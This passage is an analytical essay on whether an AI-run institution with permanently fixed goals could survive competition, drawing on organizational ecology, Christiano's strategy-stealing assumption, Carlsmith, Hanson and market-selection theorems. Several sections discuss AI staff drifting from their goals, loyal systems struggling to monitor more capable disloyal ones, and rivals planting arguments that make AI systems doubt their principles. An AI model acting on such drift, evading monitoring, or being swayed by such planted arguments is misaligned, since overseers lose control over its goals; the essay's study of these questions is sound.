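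William Barnett and Morten Hansen (1996) looked for this effect in the failure rates of Illinois banks. They found that recent experience of competition made banks less likely to fail and stronger competitors. Experience from the distant past had the opposite effect. Banks seemed to keep using lessons that no longer worked, which Barnett and Hansen call a competency trap. Facing many different generations of rivals was also harmful, presumably because adapting to one kind of rival doesn't prepare a bank for another.

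Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, give an equation for measuring these effects:

$$r_j(t) = r_j^*(t)\,\exp\left(aK_j + b_D T_{Dj} + b_R T_{Rj}\right)$$

- $r_j(t)$ is the failure rate of organization $j$ after it has spent time $t$ in the market, and $r_j^*(t)$ is what the rate would be without any history of competition.
- $K_j$ is the number of different rivals it has faced. The theory predicts that $a$ is positive, because adapting to each new rival has a cost.
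- $T_{Rj}$ is its recent experience of competition, counted in years of rivalry. Ten rivals for one year count as ten. The theory predicts that $b_R$ is negative, so that recent experience lowers the failure rate.
- $T_{Dj}$ is its distant experience. If $b_D$ is positive, old experience does harm.

Rivalry shifts gradually from recent to distant experience as it ages. A year of competing with one rival $\delta$ years ago adds $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ to the recent total and the rest to the distant total. Ten rivals from 25 years ago therefore add 2 to recent experience and 8 to distant experience.

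This suggests a problem for an institution that beat its rivals long ago and has had none since. After a century without rivals, nine-tenths of what it learned in its last year of competition counts as distant experience. If distant experience does harm, as it did among the Illinois banks, the institution could be weaker than if it had never competed. A century without rivals is well beyond what the bank data can show, so the exact fraction means little, but the direction of the effect seems plausible.

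Size can also keep an organization from being strengthened by competition. Large makers of hard disk drives led their industry in new technology, but competition did not make them stronger over time as it did small makers, because they could soften its effects.

An isolated institution would be at a disadvantage when it finally met outside rivals, even if they had learned nothing from competing, because competition would already have eliminated the weakest ones.

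Experience of competition also doesn't transfer well to new markets. Barnett and Pontikes used records of about 2,600 computer manufacturers to study what happened when some makers of midrange computers moved into the new market for microcomputers. The evidence supported their predictions that companies with a long history of competing in midrange computers would be more likely to enter the new market and more likely to fail there. They expected more of these companies to enter because managers would take past success as proof that they could handle anything. Barnett likewise concludes from research on banks and computer makers that surviving competition makes organizations stronger only in the kinds of market where they succeeded.

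Continuous competition therefore only partly protects a locked-in institution. For example, a state that keeps up with its neighbors in trade for a century may learn very little about resisting an invasion.

### When change pays

Whether adaptable organizations beat rigid ones depends on how fast their surroundings change, whether the change affects the mission or only the methods, and how much damage a failed change does.

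A made-up example shows how the value of a risky change depends on how long its benefit lasts. Suppose an organization has a 5% chance of failing each year. A major change adds 5 percentage points to that risk in the first year, and the added risk then halves each year, for a total of about 10 points. If the change also lowers the ordinary risk from 5% to 4%, the organization needs about ten years to make up for the added risk. If the surroundings shift again after five years and wipe out the benefit, the organization would have been better off not changing.

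Now suppose the surroundings have changed so much that the unchanged organization would face a risk of 8% a year. The same reorganization then makes up for its danger within two years. This is roughly the savings and loan case. Adaptable organizations do best when a shift is large and lasts a long time. Fast change doesn't always favor them, because it also shortens the useful life of each adaptation.

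An institution that is losing to competitors needs only new methods if its beliefs or technology are out of date, but it has to change its mission if its goals are holding it back. The studies of newspapers, banks and computer makers provide little evidence about the second case, because those organizations seldom needed new final goals to compete.

How much harm a failed change does depends mostly on whether the organization can undo it. A firm that has dismissed its experienced staff can't easily get them back. A change in final goals may be even harder to undo, because the institution no longer has its old goals as a reason to go back. A value-stable institution therefore has a sensible reason to be cautious, but an adaptive rival may not care which goals it ends up with as long as it wins.

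### What carries over to AI staff

Much of the difficulty of reorganizing comes from people, who need months to learn new routines, defend their departments, and sometimes quit. AI staff need not do any of this. An institution could give new instructions or training to every copy at once, test a new structure alongside the old one, and restore the saved version if the test went badly. If this cut the extra risk in the example to a tenth, even the change that had taken ten years to make up for its added risk would do so within the first year.

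Hannan and Freeman's theory therefore gives much less reason than it first appears to expect a locked-in institution to survive. Rivals' difficulty in changing safely may protect human organizations that refuse to change. AI would remove part of that protection by making rivals better at changing, although the institution could change its own methods just as easily.

Some sources of inertia don't depend on human habits. Factories, power grids and weapons take time to rebuild whoever runs them. An organization of a million AI systems could be extremely intricate, and an unnoticed dependence between two of them could cause a small change to spread. AI might improve foresight, and the working paper on inertia implies that selection would then favor rigid organizations less. But an organization's foresight about a contest is limited by how well it can predict its opponents, who would be using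 AI too.

Demand for accountability should also persist, because customers, lenders and allies will still want to know whether an organization will keep its promises. An institution that can prove its goals are fixed may be easier to trust than one whose goals could change. It has this advantage only if outsiders can check its goals and don't find them threatening.

The learning side of Red Queen competition seems to depend more on human habits. People tend to look for improvements when results fall below what they consider acceptable, so a comfortable monopoly stops looking. The owners of an AI-run institution could instruct it to keep searching, and could set up teams of AI systems to attack its plans. This should help a lot, but practice opponents have the same blind spots as the people or systems that design them. Even years of practice against real opponents didn't prepare the computer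 makers for a different market.

In March's model, an organization stops learning once everyone in it agrees. This danger could be worse for an institution run by a thousand copies of one AI system, because the copies begin with the same beliefs and so start near that point. Consulting an untouched copy of the original system, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, helps to detect drift in values but brings in no new ideas, because the copy has only the original's knowledge. March found turnover useful because the newcomers were different, and warned that it would be much less useful if the organization hired people who already agreed with it.

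An AI-run institution could avoid this by training systems on different data, giving them different tasks, and letting them test their disagreements against the world. It would have to check that they all shared its final goals without rejecting those that disagreed about facts. That may be difficult when the facts in dispute include how well the institution's goals are serving it.

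## What fixed goals cost in a contest

A strong reply to the argument from selection is that lock-in can survive competition because an institution with stable values can still copy its rivals' methods. Almost any goal takes money, energy and weapons, so a state that wants to preserve a religion forever and a state that wants to build as many statues as possible could run the same factories and fight with the same drones. In that case, neither loses anything by fixing its final goal.

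Finnveden and colleagues lean toward this view. They expect values to constrain AI systems much less than they constrain people, once developers know how to give AI the goals they intend. A conscript may fight badly because he doesn't care about the war, but an AI system that wants the statues has every reason to fight well. They add that a technology that favors certain values matters only when the competing coalitions start out roughly equal, because it wouldn't let a powerless group overthrow a dominant one. Unfortunately, an institution with rivals is usually roughly equal to them.

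### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known version of this reply is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The name comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and an extra stone never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof requires both players to have the same moves available, but nobody needs to know what the strategy would have been.

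Christiano applied the idea to the long-run future, using an argument he took from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with goals that nobody intended control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. We can treat the people as 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If every group can gather influence as well as the AI systems can, then by symmetry all hundred parties should expect equal shares, and people end up with 99% of the influence.

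The argument works only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds. This assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much influence. Christiano wanted this influence to be flexible, so that people could decide later how to use it. A locked-in institution doesn't need that flexibility, because its goals are already fixed.

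The assumption is most convincing for ordinary ways of getting richer. An AI system that works for people can make the same investments as one that doesn't, and the only difference is who receives the profits. Christiano treated the assumption as a plausible default and looked for ways it could fail. He did not claim a clean proof that it extends to every kind of influence.

By the same reasoning, an institution with a tenth of the world's power could expect a tenth of the future, provided that nine separate powers of equal size hold the rest. It can't count on that share if the nine act together. Christiano points out that some strategies depend on how many others share your values, and that a majority can copy these from a minority but not the reverse. For example, nine allied powers can shut the tenth out of their markets, but if the tenth boycotts them, it will mostly hurt itself.

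### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which are closely related:

- It may be hard to make AI systems pursue what people want, or to build institutions that do. Goals that are easy to measure would then have an advantage.
- Human values may drift as one generation replaces another.
- People are fragile. They have to stay alive, and they also have to avoid being talked into things they would regret.
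- Some values may be easier to argue for than others.
- A party that cares less about a catastrophe can threaten to cause one, or take reckless risks that others would refuse.
- AI systems with one simple goal may find it easier to coordinate than people who want many different things.
- Strange possibilities involving simulated worlds might favor some values.
- People want things other than long-run influence, such as enjoying life now or keeping to moral rules.

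Christiano was comparing people with AI systems. An AI-run institution already has some of the advantages that worried him, because its values need not drift between generations and its staff can all share one goal. It could use these advantages against human-run rivals. The other exceptions still apply if its goals involve people, moral rules or a strong wish to avoid catastrophe.

Copying a strategy may not help when the sides can threaten each other. Taylor's argument assumes a fixed total, so that one side's loss is always another's gain, but a war can destroy what both sides want. Suppose an institution and its rival can each program their weapons to start a war unless the other surrenders. War has a 50% chance of ruining everything, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The institution values its own victory at 10, the rival's victory at 6 and ruin at 0. The rival values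 its own victory at 10 and everything else at 0.

If the rival makes the threat first, surrender is worth 6 to the institution and war is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 4, so the institution surrenders. If the institution makes the same threat first, surrender is worth 0 to the rival and war is worth 2.5, so the rival refuses. The institution loses because it thinks a world run by its rival is much better than no world. If it considered defeat as bad as ruin, it would refuse to surrender too. Fixed goals can therefore help in bargaining, but the goals that help most are fanatical ones.

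### Arms races and rivals that only want to grow

In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from races that leave everyone worse off. The two need different solutions, though people often treat them as one problem.

A made-up example shows the difference. Two powers each own 100 units of resources and compete for unclaimed territory worth another 200. They win territory in proportion to what they spend on the race. A power that spends $c$ while its rival spends $r$ ends up with

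$$100 - c + 200\,\frac{c}{c+r}$$

This is largest when $c = \sqrt{200r} - r$. If both powers want to end up with as much as possible, each spends 50, wins half the territory and finishes with 150. If they had agreed to split the territory without racing, each would have finished with 200.

The race wastes a quarter of what the two powers could have had, but it doesn't favor either side's goals. Both would gain from an agreement, and AI might make one easier to reach. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that rivals could send AI delegates to negotiate and then have them forget everything except the deal. This would help when each side fears revealing its secrets.

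Carlsmith's locust-like rival cares only about how much territory it takes. If it replaces one of the powers, it spends all 100 units on the race, because it doesn't want resources for building something later. The institution does best for itself by spending about 41. It then wins 29% of the territory and finishes with 117, while the rival finishes with 141.

The institution could keep level with its rival by copying it and spending everything, but both would then finish with 100, and the institution would give up 17 units of what it values. If it keeps those units, it falls behind. An agreement won't help, because an even split would give the rival only 100 units of territory instead of 141.

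The rival's advantage depends on the size of the prize. If the territory were worth 400 or more, the institution would want to spend everything too, so the two would finish equal. If it were worth less than 100, the rival would spend all its resources and finish with less than the institution had kept. An institution that could compete hard first and enjoy its resources later would also spend more than the institution does in this single round.

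Carlsmith admits to choosing a convenient opponent. Some imaginable set of values would almost certainly have an advantage over one's own. A locust-like rival is dangerous only if somebody creates it, but an adaptive rival could gradually become one. Each time it stops caring about something that takes a lot of resources to pursue, it gets slightly more competitive, and it has no fixed goals to keep it from going further.

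### Goals that get in the way

Most of the other failures on Carlsmith's list can happen against a more ordinary rival. An institution may refuse to lie, break treaties or attack civilians while its rival does all three. How much this hurts the institution depends on how often the forbidden act would have been useful. A rule against breaking treaties might even help the institution overall, since others will be more willing to sign treaties with it.

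An unbreakable rule can also help an enemy make plans. A rival that knows the institution will never bomb a hospital can put its command center under one. The institution can win allies' trust by proving that its goals are fixed, but its enemies also learn from that proof what it will never do.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that competitive pressures during very rapid growth could favor the least morally conscientious actors. Its example of "value erosion" is a society that hands more and more of its functions to AI because competition rewards this, and loses valuable parts of life along the way. But competition doesn't always reward bad behavior. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that it lowers the cost of goods and helps true or useful ideas spread in science.

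Some effective strategies may cause what an institution is meant to prevent. Suppose the most productive economy required a lot of suffering or tyranny. An institution meant to prevent suffering could copy that economy, but would defeat its own purpose. Carlsmith notes that the good record of liberal societies covers only about a century and a few kinds of political system, which is weak evidence that no crueler system could outcompete them.

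A rule against a strategy usually handicaps an institution more than a dislike of it does. An institution that dislikes causing harm can still cause a little when its survival is at stake, but one with an absolute rule against it can't, even if obeying the rule lets a much crueler rival take over.

Some goals may also be easier to win support for. A promise to make everyone rich persuades more easily than a complicated theory of justice. An AI-run institution still needs allies and customers, and perhaps the consent of people who can overrule it, even though it doesn't have to win over its staff. Less reflective rivals may also gain an advantage, at least for a while, because they can adopt a profitable plan without asking whether they would approve of it after some thought.

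There may be no single ranking of goals from most to least competitive. Carlsmith points out that goal A can beat goal B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. A ban on deception might be a serious handicap against a rival that specializes in espionage but hardly matter against one that relies on mass-produced drones. So no one can calculate how much a goal hurts an institution's chances without knowing who its rivals are.

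### The cost of staying the same

The disadvantages so far belong to the cost of values, which is the competitive loss an institution suffers because of what its goals require or forbid. Carlsmith's list also includes rivals that don't care whether their own values drift and therefore use no resources to prevent it. They avoid the cost of stability, which is the loss caused by the measures an institution uses to keep its goals from changing. These measures would disadvantage even an institution with perfectly competitive goals.

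Only part of this spending is a disadvantage, because an adaptive rival's leaders will also test and supervise their AI systems to keep them from rebelling, getting hacked or going wrong at random. The institution falls behind only to the extent that keeping AI systems permanently loyal costs more than keeping them loyal to whoever is currently in charge.

Finnveden and colleagues describe several safeguards that an institution could use if learning sometimes changed its AI systems' values. They designed these mainly to show that stability is possible, and they don't estimate how much each would disadvantage the institution in a contest. The estimates below are rough guesses.

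The institution can reset a system to an earlier, well-tested state before its goals have had time to drift, but the system then loses what it has learned on the job. If the institution resets it every thirteen weeks and it takes a week to catch up each time, it loses about 8% of its working time. The institution can reduce this loss by finding the smallest change that gives a trusted system a new skill, then testing the changed version thoroughly before copying it.

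An AI that has spent months researching a problem might have drifted, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less experienced copies of it approve each of its insights or designs. If these supervisors need a tenth as much time as the original, they add 10% to the computing required. Having three systems vote on the most important 2% of the work adds another 4%.

Together, these measures would require nearly a quarter more computing power for the same useful work. A rival might well use half as much extra computing power on similar precautions for its own reasons, which would narrow the gap. The gap would be smaller still if computing made up only part of the institution's expenses.

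Delays could be worse than the computing bill. In a cyberattack that lasts a few minutes, an institution can't wait for a panel of supervisors to discuss its reply, so it would have to approve plans in advance or trust the systems to respond on their own. A rival could also deliberately make supervision more expensive. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could test beforehand, so an enemy might send it many strange inputs.

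An institution can repeatedly test its AI systems by simulating emergencies to see whether they stay loyal, and by examining their internal computations for signs of new goals. This works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. To upgrade safely, the institution might therefore take small steps, using several testers and extra computing power to check each slightly stronger system.

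Testing each small step takes time. Suppose a rival and the institution each take six months to build a new generation of AI, but the institution spends two more months testing each one before trusting it to build the next. After four years, the rival has built eight generations and the institution six. If the institution could start on the next generation while still testing the current one, it might stay only two months behind.

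If some argument reliably makes AI systems doubt the institution's principles, the institution can train simpler systems to recognize it and keep it away from the rest. When a decision seems to require the argument, the institution can choose an option that is safe but not the best. This puts the institution at little disadvantage if the argument is an obscure piece of moral philosophy. The disadvantage could be very large if the argument belongs to a useful subject, such as the study of how minds form goals, because rivals would continue to study that subject.

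Rivals might also use such ideas against the institution. An argument that confused its AI systems would be very useful to a rival, who could broadcast it or hide it in ordinary business documents.

A world government could choose to halt technological progress completely, but an institution with rivals would fall further behind them every year if it did the same. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that purely technological progress would cause much drift, so the institution could probably keep developing technology while being careful about philosophy.

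Finnveden and colleagues also expect a world with advanced AI to be so rich that it could easily afford stability. This is a good reason to think people will be willing to pay for stability, but it helps less in a contest, because rivals will be rich too. An institution that spends 10% more of its income on stability than its rivals do is at the same relative disadvantage whether everyone is rich or poor.

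Adding safeguards gradually helps more. An institution could start with enough to stay stable for a few decades and add others later. It might devote few resources to them while a rival is close behind and more once the danger has passed, but its goals would then be least secure during the most dangerous part of the contest.

### When the most stable AI is not the best AI

Besides slowing the institution down, safeguards might keep it from using the most capable AI systems, because it may have no way to keep those systems' goals stable. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an institution might rely on less effective AI because that AI's goals are more stable, and that superior AI systems would then threaten the institution.

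The threat would exist even inside the institution's borders. A loyal AI system can monitor a disloyal one only if it understands what the other is doing, which is difficult when the disloyal system is much better at the task. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution might have to keep its own AI among the most advanced, possibly by banning anything better. It would need enough surveillance to hold technology at a level its loyal systems can handle.

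An institution with rivals can ban superior AI only at home, and people abroad may use that AI to design better weapons or break into the institution's computers. The institution could use more of its weaker systems, which may be enough if the gap in ability is small. It could persuade its rivals to accept a common limit, but they would have to give up an advantage. Otherwise it has to adopt the better AI and risk losing its goals from the inside.

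The likelihood of this dilemma depends a lot on whether AI systems' goals are separate from their skills. If they are, the institution can upgrade everything else without changing the goals, and would give up very little to keep them stable. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and those of AI systems might be too. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that AI will have a separate module for values. If skills and goals are mixed, every improvement in skill could disturb the goals, and the institution would have to keep testing them for as long as it kept upgrading its systems.

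### Two institutions with the same methods

Two imaginary institutions, Haven and Forge, show how values alone can put an institution at a disadvantage. They have the same factories, AI systems, military plans and safeguards against drift, and each produces 100 units a year. Haven's goals require it to keep ten million people safe and comfortable. Forge's goal is to run an endless calculation on the largest possible computer, and nobody lives there. AI does all the work in both places, so Haven's people add nothing to its output.

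| | Haven | Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Supporting the population | 5 | 0 |
| Defending factories and data centers | 20 | 20 |
| Defending cities | 10 | 0 |
| Left for growth and weapons | 65 | 80 |

With these invented numbers, Haven has 19% less than Forge to spend on growth and weapons. Defending the people costs twice as much as feeding and housing them.

Forge can also threaten Haven with disasters that would hardly affect Forge itself, a problem the table leaves out. For example, Forge could engineer a deadly virus. Haven could copy it in a week, but Forge has nobody to infect. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilization could survive years of darkened skies on nuclear power or stored energy. Haven's people would need food. If Haven gave up 10 units a year to be left alone, it would have 55 left, compared with Forge's 90.

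Haven can threaten Forge's computers, and Forge cares about the calculation they run. With equal arsenals, each side could destroy a lot of what the other values. But Forge can keep copies of its software in many places and start again after an attack, while Haven can't bring back people who have died. Haven would need shelters, food stores and clean air for ten million people to be as hard to threaten as Forge.

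The share of output Haven needs to support its population depends on what it has promised. If it promised a certain standard of living and the population stays the same size, support still takes 5 units, which is only half a percent of output once output reaches 1,000. If it promised its people 5% of everything it produces, the share stays at 5% however much output grows. The resources needed to protect them could rise or fall, depending on whether weapons improve faster than shelters.

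### Cheap goals and expensive goals

A fixed goal handicaps an institution least when it only affects what the institution does with its resources after the contest. Forge's calculation is close to this, since Forge could build weapons first and run the calculation later. Other goals handicap an institution more because they require resources immediately, restrict its methods or give its enemies something to attack.

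| What the goal requires | Example | Likely cost in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that can wait | Building monuments after the rivals are gone | Almost nothing |
| A fixed amount every year | Maintaining an archive | Small, and shrinking as the economy grows |
| A fixed share of output every year | Giving citizens 5% of income | Lasting |
| Never using a certain method | Refusing to use biological weapons | Small unless the method becomes decisive |
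| Having people do essential work | Requiring human judges and officers | Large once AI is faster and cheaper |
| Protecting something fragile | Keeping a population or a wilderness safe | Large if attack is easy |
| Controlling what outsiders do | Ending a religion everywhere | Large, because it makes enemies |
| Preventing change | Banning new technology | Eventually ruinous |

Goals that involve creating something tend to handicap an institution less in a contest than goals that involve preventing something. An institution that wants to create happy lives can postpone this for a century and make up for it afterwards, while one that wants to prevent suffering can't undo the suffering its own war has caused.

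Two institutions with similar ideals could therefore face very different disadvantages in a contest. One that aims for long-run human flourishing could accept terrible losses and rebuild, while one that must never let any of its present citizens come to harm would be easy to blackmail.

The founders also have to choose without knowing which methods will matter. If a state had, in 1950, permanently banned weapons that choose their own targets, the ban would have done it no harm for decades, but could later make it lose a war between swarms of drones. An adaptive rival with the same rule could drop it on the first day of the war.

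## How fast a small disadvantage adds up

A disadvantage too small to make an institution lose a war can still leave it with almost no influence, because differences in growth compound. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson gives the example of a firm with slightly higher production costs than its competitors. The firm can be fairly sure of lasting another year, but it is less likely to stay profitable for decades. An institution meant to last a million years has to worry about disadvantages far smaller than any firm would notice.

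### The growth-gap model

Suppose two institutions have sizes $X$ and $Y$, measured in wealth or some other resource, and grow at constant rates $g_X$ and $g_Y$. After $t$ years the ratio of their sizes is

$$\frac{Y(t)}{X(t)} = \frac{Y(0)}{X(0)}\,e^{(g_Y - g_X)t}$$

Only the gap between the two rates affects the ratio. If the institutions start equal, the slower one falls to 1% of the total when its rival is 99 times as large. This happens when the gap multiplied by the number of years reaches the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6.

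| Gap in growth, percentage points a year | Years until the slower one has 10% | Years until it has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 92 |
| 1 | 220 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 2,200 | 4,600 |

The losing institution can still get much richer in the meantime. If the two institutions grow at 2% and 3% a year, then after 460 years the slower one is almost 10,000 times its original size and the faster one is almost a million times its original size.

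A head start helps little. With a gap of one percentage point, an institution that begins with 90% of the total falls to 1% in about 680 years, only 220 years later than one that begins with half. An institution that begins with half would keep even 1% for a million years only if the gap stayed below about 0.0005 percentage points.

Of every 100 units produced, the imaginary institution Haven had 65 left for growth and weapons, while its rival Forge had 80. If growth is proportional to what is left and Forge grows at 5% a year, Haven grows at about 4.1% and falls to 1% of their combined economy in about 490 years. If Forge grows at 30% a year, Haven falls to 1% in only about 82 years. In both cases, Forge's economy doubles about 35 times over that period.

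AI could therefore bring the result much sooner without making the handicap any worse. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* suggests that the world economy might enter a new era this century in which it doubles every two weeks, so 35 doublings would take about sixteen months. The estimate is very speculative because it rests on only a few past changes in growth, but doublings are a better measure than years of how much time an institution has.

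### Gaps that close and gaps that luck hides

The model's weakest assumption is that the gap stays constant. The slower institution may close it by copying its rival's methods, and a fixed cost matters less as an economy grows. Suppose two economies each start at 100 units and grow at 5% a year, but one must also spend 1 unit every year on an archive. The archive takes a fifth of that economy's growth at first and almost none after a century or two. Its size levels off at 80% of its rival's, which gives it about 44% of the total. An institution's share can fall toward zero only if the cost keeps growing along with the economy.

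Luck makes a small gap hard to see. Suppose the difference between the two growth rates varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The effect of a constant gap grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. The effect of a one-point gap is as large as the typical effect of luck after 25 years, but a gap of 0.1 points takes 2,500 years to get there. Leaders who would give up an expensive policy if they knew it was ruining them might not find out for many generations.

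### Patience and accuracy

The growth-gap model doesn't explain why one institution grows faster than another. Economists have studied part of this question by asking which investors end up with the wealth in a market. According to the market selection hypothesis, trading moves wealth toward people who make better decisions. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts that the economist Armen Alchian compared this in 1950 to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Similarly, an institution only has to be better than its actual rivals to win.

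Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of the hypothesis for equally patient investors. Those who predict accurately prosper most and drive the others out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis and found that survival depends on patience as well as accuracy.

An investor's discount factor measures patience. It is the value the investor puts on a benefit next year as a fraction of its value now. With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit a century away is worth 37% of the same benefit today, and with 0.96 it is worth less than 2%.

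Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_{ik}}$$

- $\beta_i$ is investor $i$'s discount factor.
- $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$.
- $q_{ik}$ is the probability that investor $i$ gives to that outcome.

The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero for correct beliefs and positive for all others. The theorem is that any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls toward zero with probability 1.

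Suppose a fair coin decides each year which of two investments pays off. A patient institution wrongly believes that heads has a 60% chance, while its less patient rival knows the true odds.

| | Patient institution | Accurate rival |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Logarithm of the discount factor | −0.010 | −0.041 |
| Penalty for error | 0.020 | 0 |
| Survival index | −0.030 | −0.041 |

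The patient institution wins because its advantage of 0.031 from patience exceeds the penalty of 0.020 from its mistake. If each investor's benefit from consumption is logarithmic, the patient institution saves 99% of its wealth each year and puts 60% of those savings on heads, while the rival saves 96% and puts 50% on heads. The institution's wealth relative to the rival's rises by about 24% when heads comes up and falls by 17.5% when tails comes up, so after one of each it has gained about 2% on the rival.

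This is roughly a one-percentage-point gap in growth, so a rival that starts with an equal share would typically fall to 1% in about 440 years. But because the institution is also making large bets, it would still have about a one-in-six chance of being behind after 380 years.

Patience can't make up for every mistake, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the error. If the institution thought heads had a 65% chance, the penalty would be 0.047 and the institution would eventually lose everything. It would break even if it put the chance at about 62%.

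A locked-in institution could well be more patient than its rivals. Its AI staff don't retire, and it may value the distant future as much as the present. A government facing an election, or a founder hoping to see results, has reasons to spend sooner. But an adaptive rival could become just as patient, and competition among many such rivals would tend to favor those that did.

Patience is the only one of an investor's tastes that appears in the index. The other tastes in the theorem concern only how much benefit an investor gets from different amounts of a single good. The model doesn't include a refusal to build certain weapons or a wish to protect a fragile population, so the theorem doesn't show that institutions can compete equally well whatever they want.

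### Where the theorem fails

The theorem assumes a fixed number of investors who live forever and maximize expected benefit. They always want more consumption, but each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before, and a little consumption is extremely valuable to them when they have almost none. None of them rules out anything that could happen. The world's total resources stay between fixed upper and lower limits, and everybody honors contracts. Markets are complete, meaning people can buy a claim that pays out in any particular circumstance. The simple index above applies when the odds are the same every year and each year's outcome is independent of the last, although Blume and Easley derive similar results for more complicated patterns.

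Without complete markets, people may be unable to bet against someone else's mistake. Blume and Easley construct an example with only one asset for sale and two equally patient buyers who disagree about its return. One correctly expects 2 for every unit invested, and the other expects 3. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten periods. A market in bets on the return would let the accurate buyer profit from the disagreement instead.

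The economists Coury and Sciubba find that incomplete markets let a range of beliefs survive, including some that never converge on the truth, however patient the investors are. But Blume and Easley note Sandroni's point that such markets still favor investors with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility. Rival states face very incomplete markets. Nobody can easily sell a claim that pays out if a particular secret weapon works, and the loser of a world war would probably not honor it.

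Economic growth also changes the result, because it makes investors' tastes matter again. Let $\gamma$ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as an investor gets richer. When consumption doubles, the value of another unit falls by half if $\gamma$ is 1 and by three-quarters if $\gamma$ is 2. In an example by Blume and Easley, growth at rate $g$ adds $(1-\gamma)g$ to an investor's index.

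Suppose growth is 3% a year, the patient institution from the table has a $\gamma$ of 2, and its rival has a $\gamma$ of 1. The patient institution's index drops from −0.030 to −0.060 while the rival's stays at −0.041, so the rival now wins. Because it expects to be rich later, the patient institution sees less reason to save. An institution whose goals are easy to satisfy may have this problem, since the better off it gets, the less it gains from growing further.

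*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) examines investors who differ only in their beliefs. It shows that accurate investors win if total resources are bounded or if relative risk aversion $\gamma$, which can vary with consumption, stays below some limit. Outside these cases, investors with worse forecasts can survive even in complete markets.

Selection may also take too long to matter. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, used realistic numbers in a similar model and found that selection is "excessively slow" when investors have the same preferences. Even slight differences in preferences could let an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong dominate the market. Slow selection offers little protection to an institution that might last a million years, but those small differences should concern it.

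Two institutions that tie don't necessarily share the world peacefully. If two equally patient institutions believe the fair coin's chance of heads is 60% and 40%, their errors and indexes are equal. In the logarithmic case, every toss multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 1.5 in favor of the one that guessed better. Ten more heads than tails is an ordinary result after 100 tosses, and it would make one institution 58 times as rich as the other. Blume and Easley show that each would repeatedly come close to owning everything. In a real contest, the poorer institution might not last until its luck turned.

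### Competing first and spending later

A patient institution whose goals take a lot of resources can put everything into competing at first and pursue those goals once the contest is over. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 with an example in which two neighboring civilizations begin to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the other only wants to spread as fast as possible, similar to Carlsmith's locust-like rival.

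Both civilizations send out probes that can build copies of themselves. A probe needs an enormous amount of information about navigation and technology, and instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to it. The rest of the probe could weigh far more than its memory, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow the journey by only one part in a trillion. While the fast expanders travel 10 billion light-years, the other civilization would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four days at nearly the speed of light. Uneven distances between stars would affect arrival times much more than this delay.

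The instructions don't even need to describe a happy life. They could simply tell the probe to obey orders that will arrive later.

This strategy takes extraordinary self-control, because someone has to keep preparing for a goal for perhaps billions of years without enjoying any of the results or coming to value the preparation for its own sake. Stable values would help. An adaptive rival that postponed its happy lives for that long might no longer want them by the time it could have them, whereas error correction could keep a locked-in institution's original instructions intact. The strategy doesn't work for goals that require using resources now.

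*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on which values are likely to spread through space, calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument" and describes it as far from unassailable. The post also points out that early lock-in would limit selection. Once a civilization has fixed its goals, its members can no longer gradually replace them with more expansionist ones. That leaves only selection between civilizations, which, according to the post, would probably have much less variety to work with.

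### Burning resources to travel faster

Fourteen years before Shulman's argument, Hanson had reached a bleaker conclusion about the same kind of race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up its resources, and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody owns an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. Colonists have different or changeable values, and the race has gone on long enough for the fastest strategy to take over the frontier. That strategy solves the problem

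$$\text{maximize } \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{R}{C A} \ge 1$$

- $x$ is the distance a seed flies, and $T$ is the time between one landing and the next.
- $R$ is what the colony can spend on seeds when it launches them.
- $C$ is the cost of one seed.
- $A$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

The colony launches $R/C$ seeds, of which $R/(CA)$ survive on average. If two survived on average, some colonists could launch earlier or send seeds farther, lose more of them, and still leave enough descendants to pull ahead. Others would have to do the same or fall behind. This continues until only one seed from each oasis survives on average, and all the other resources used for launching have gone toward speed.

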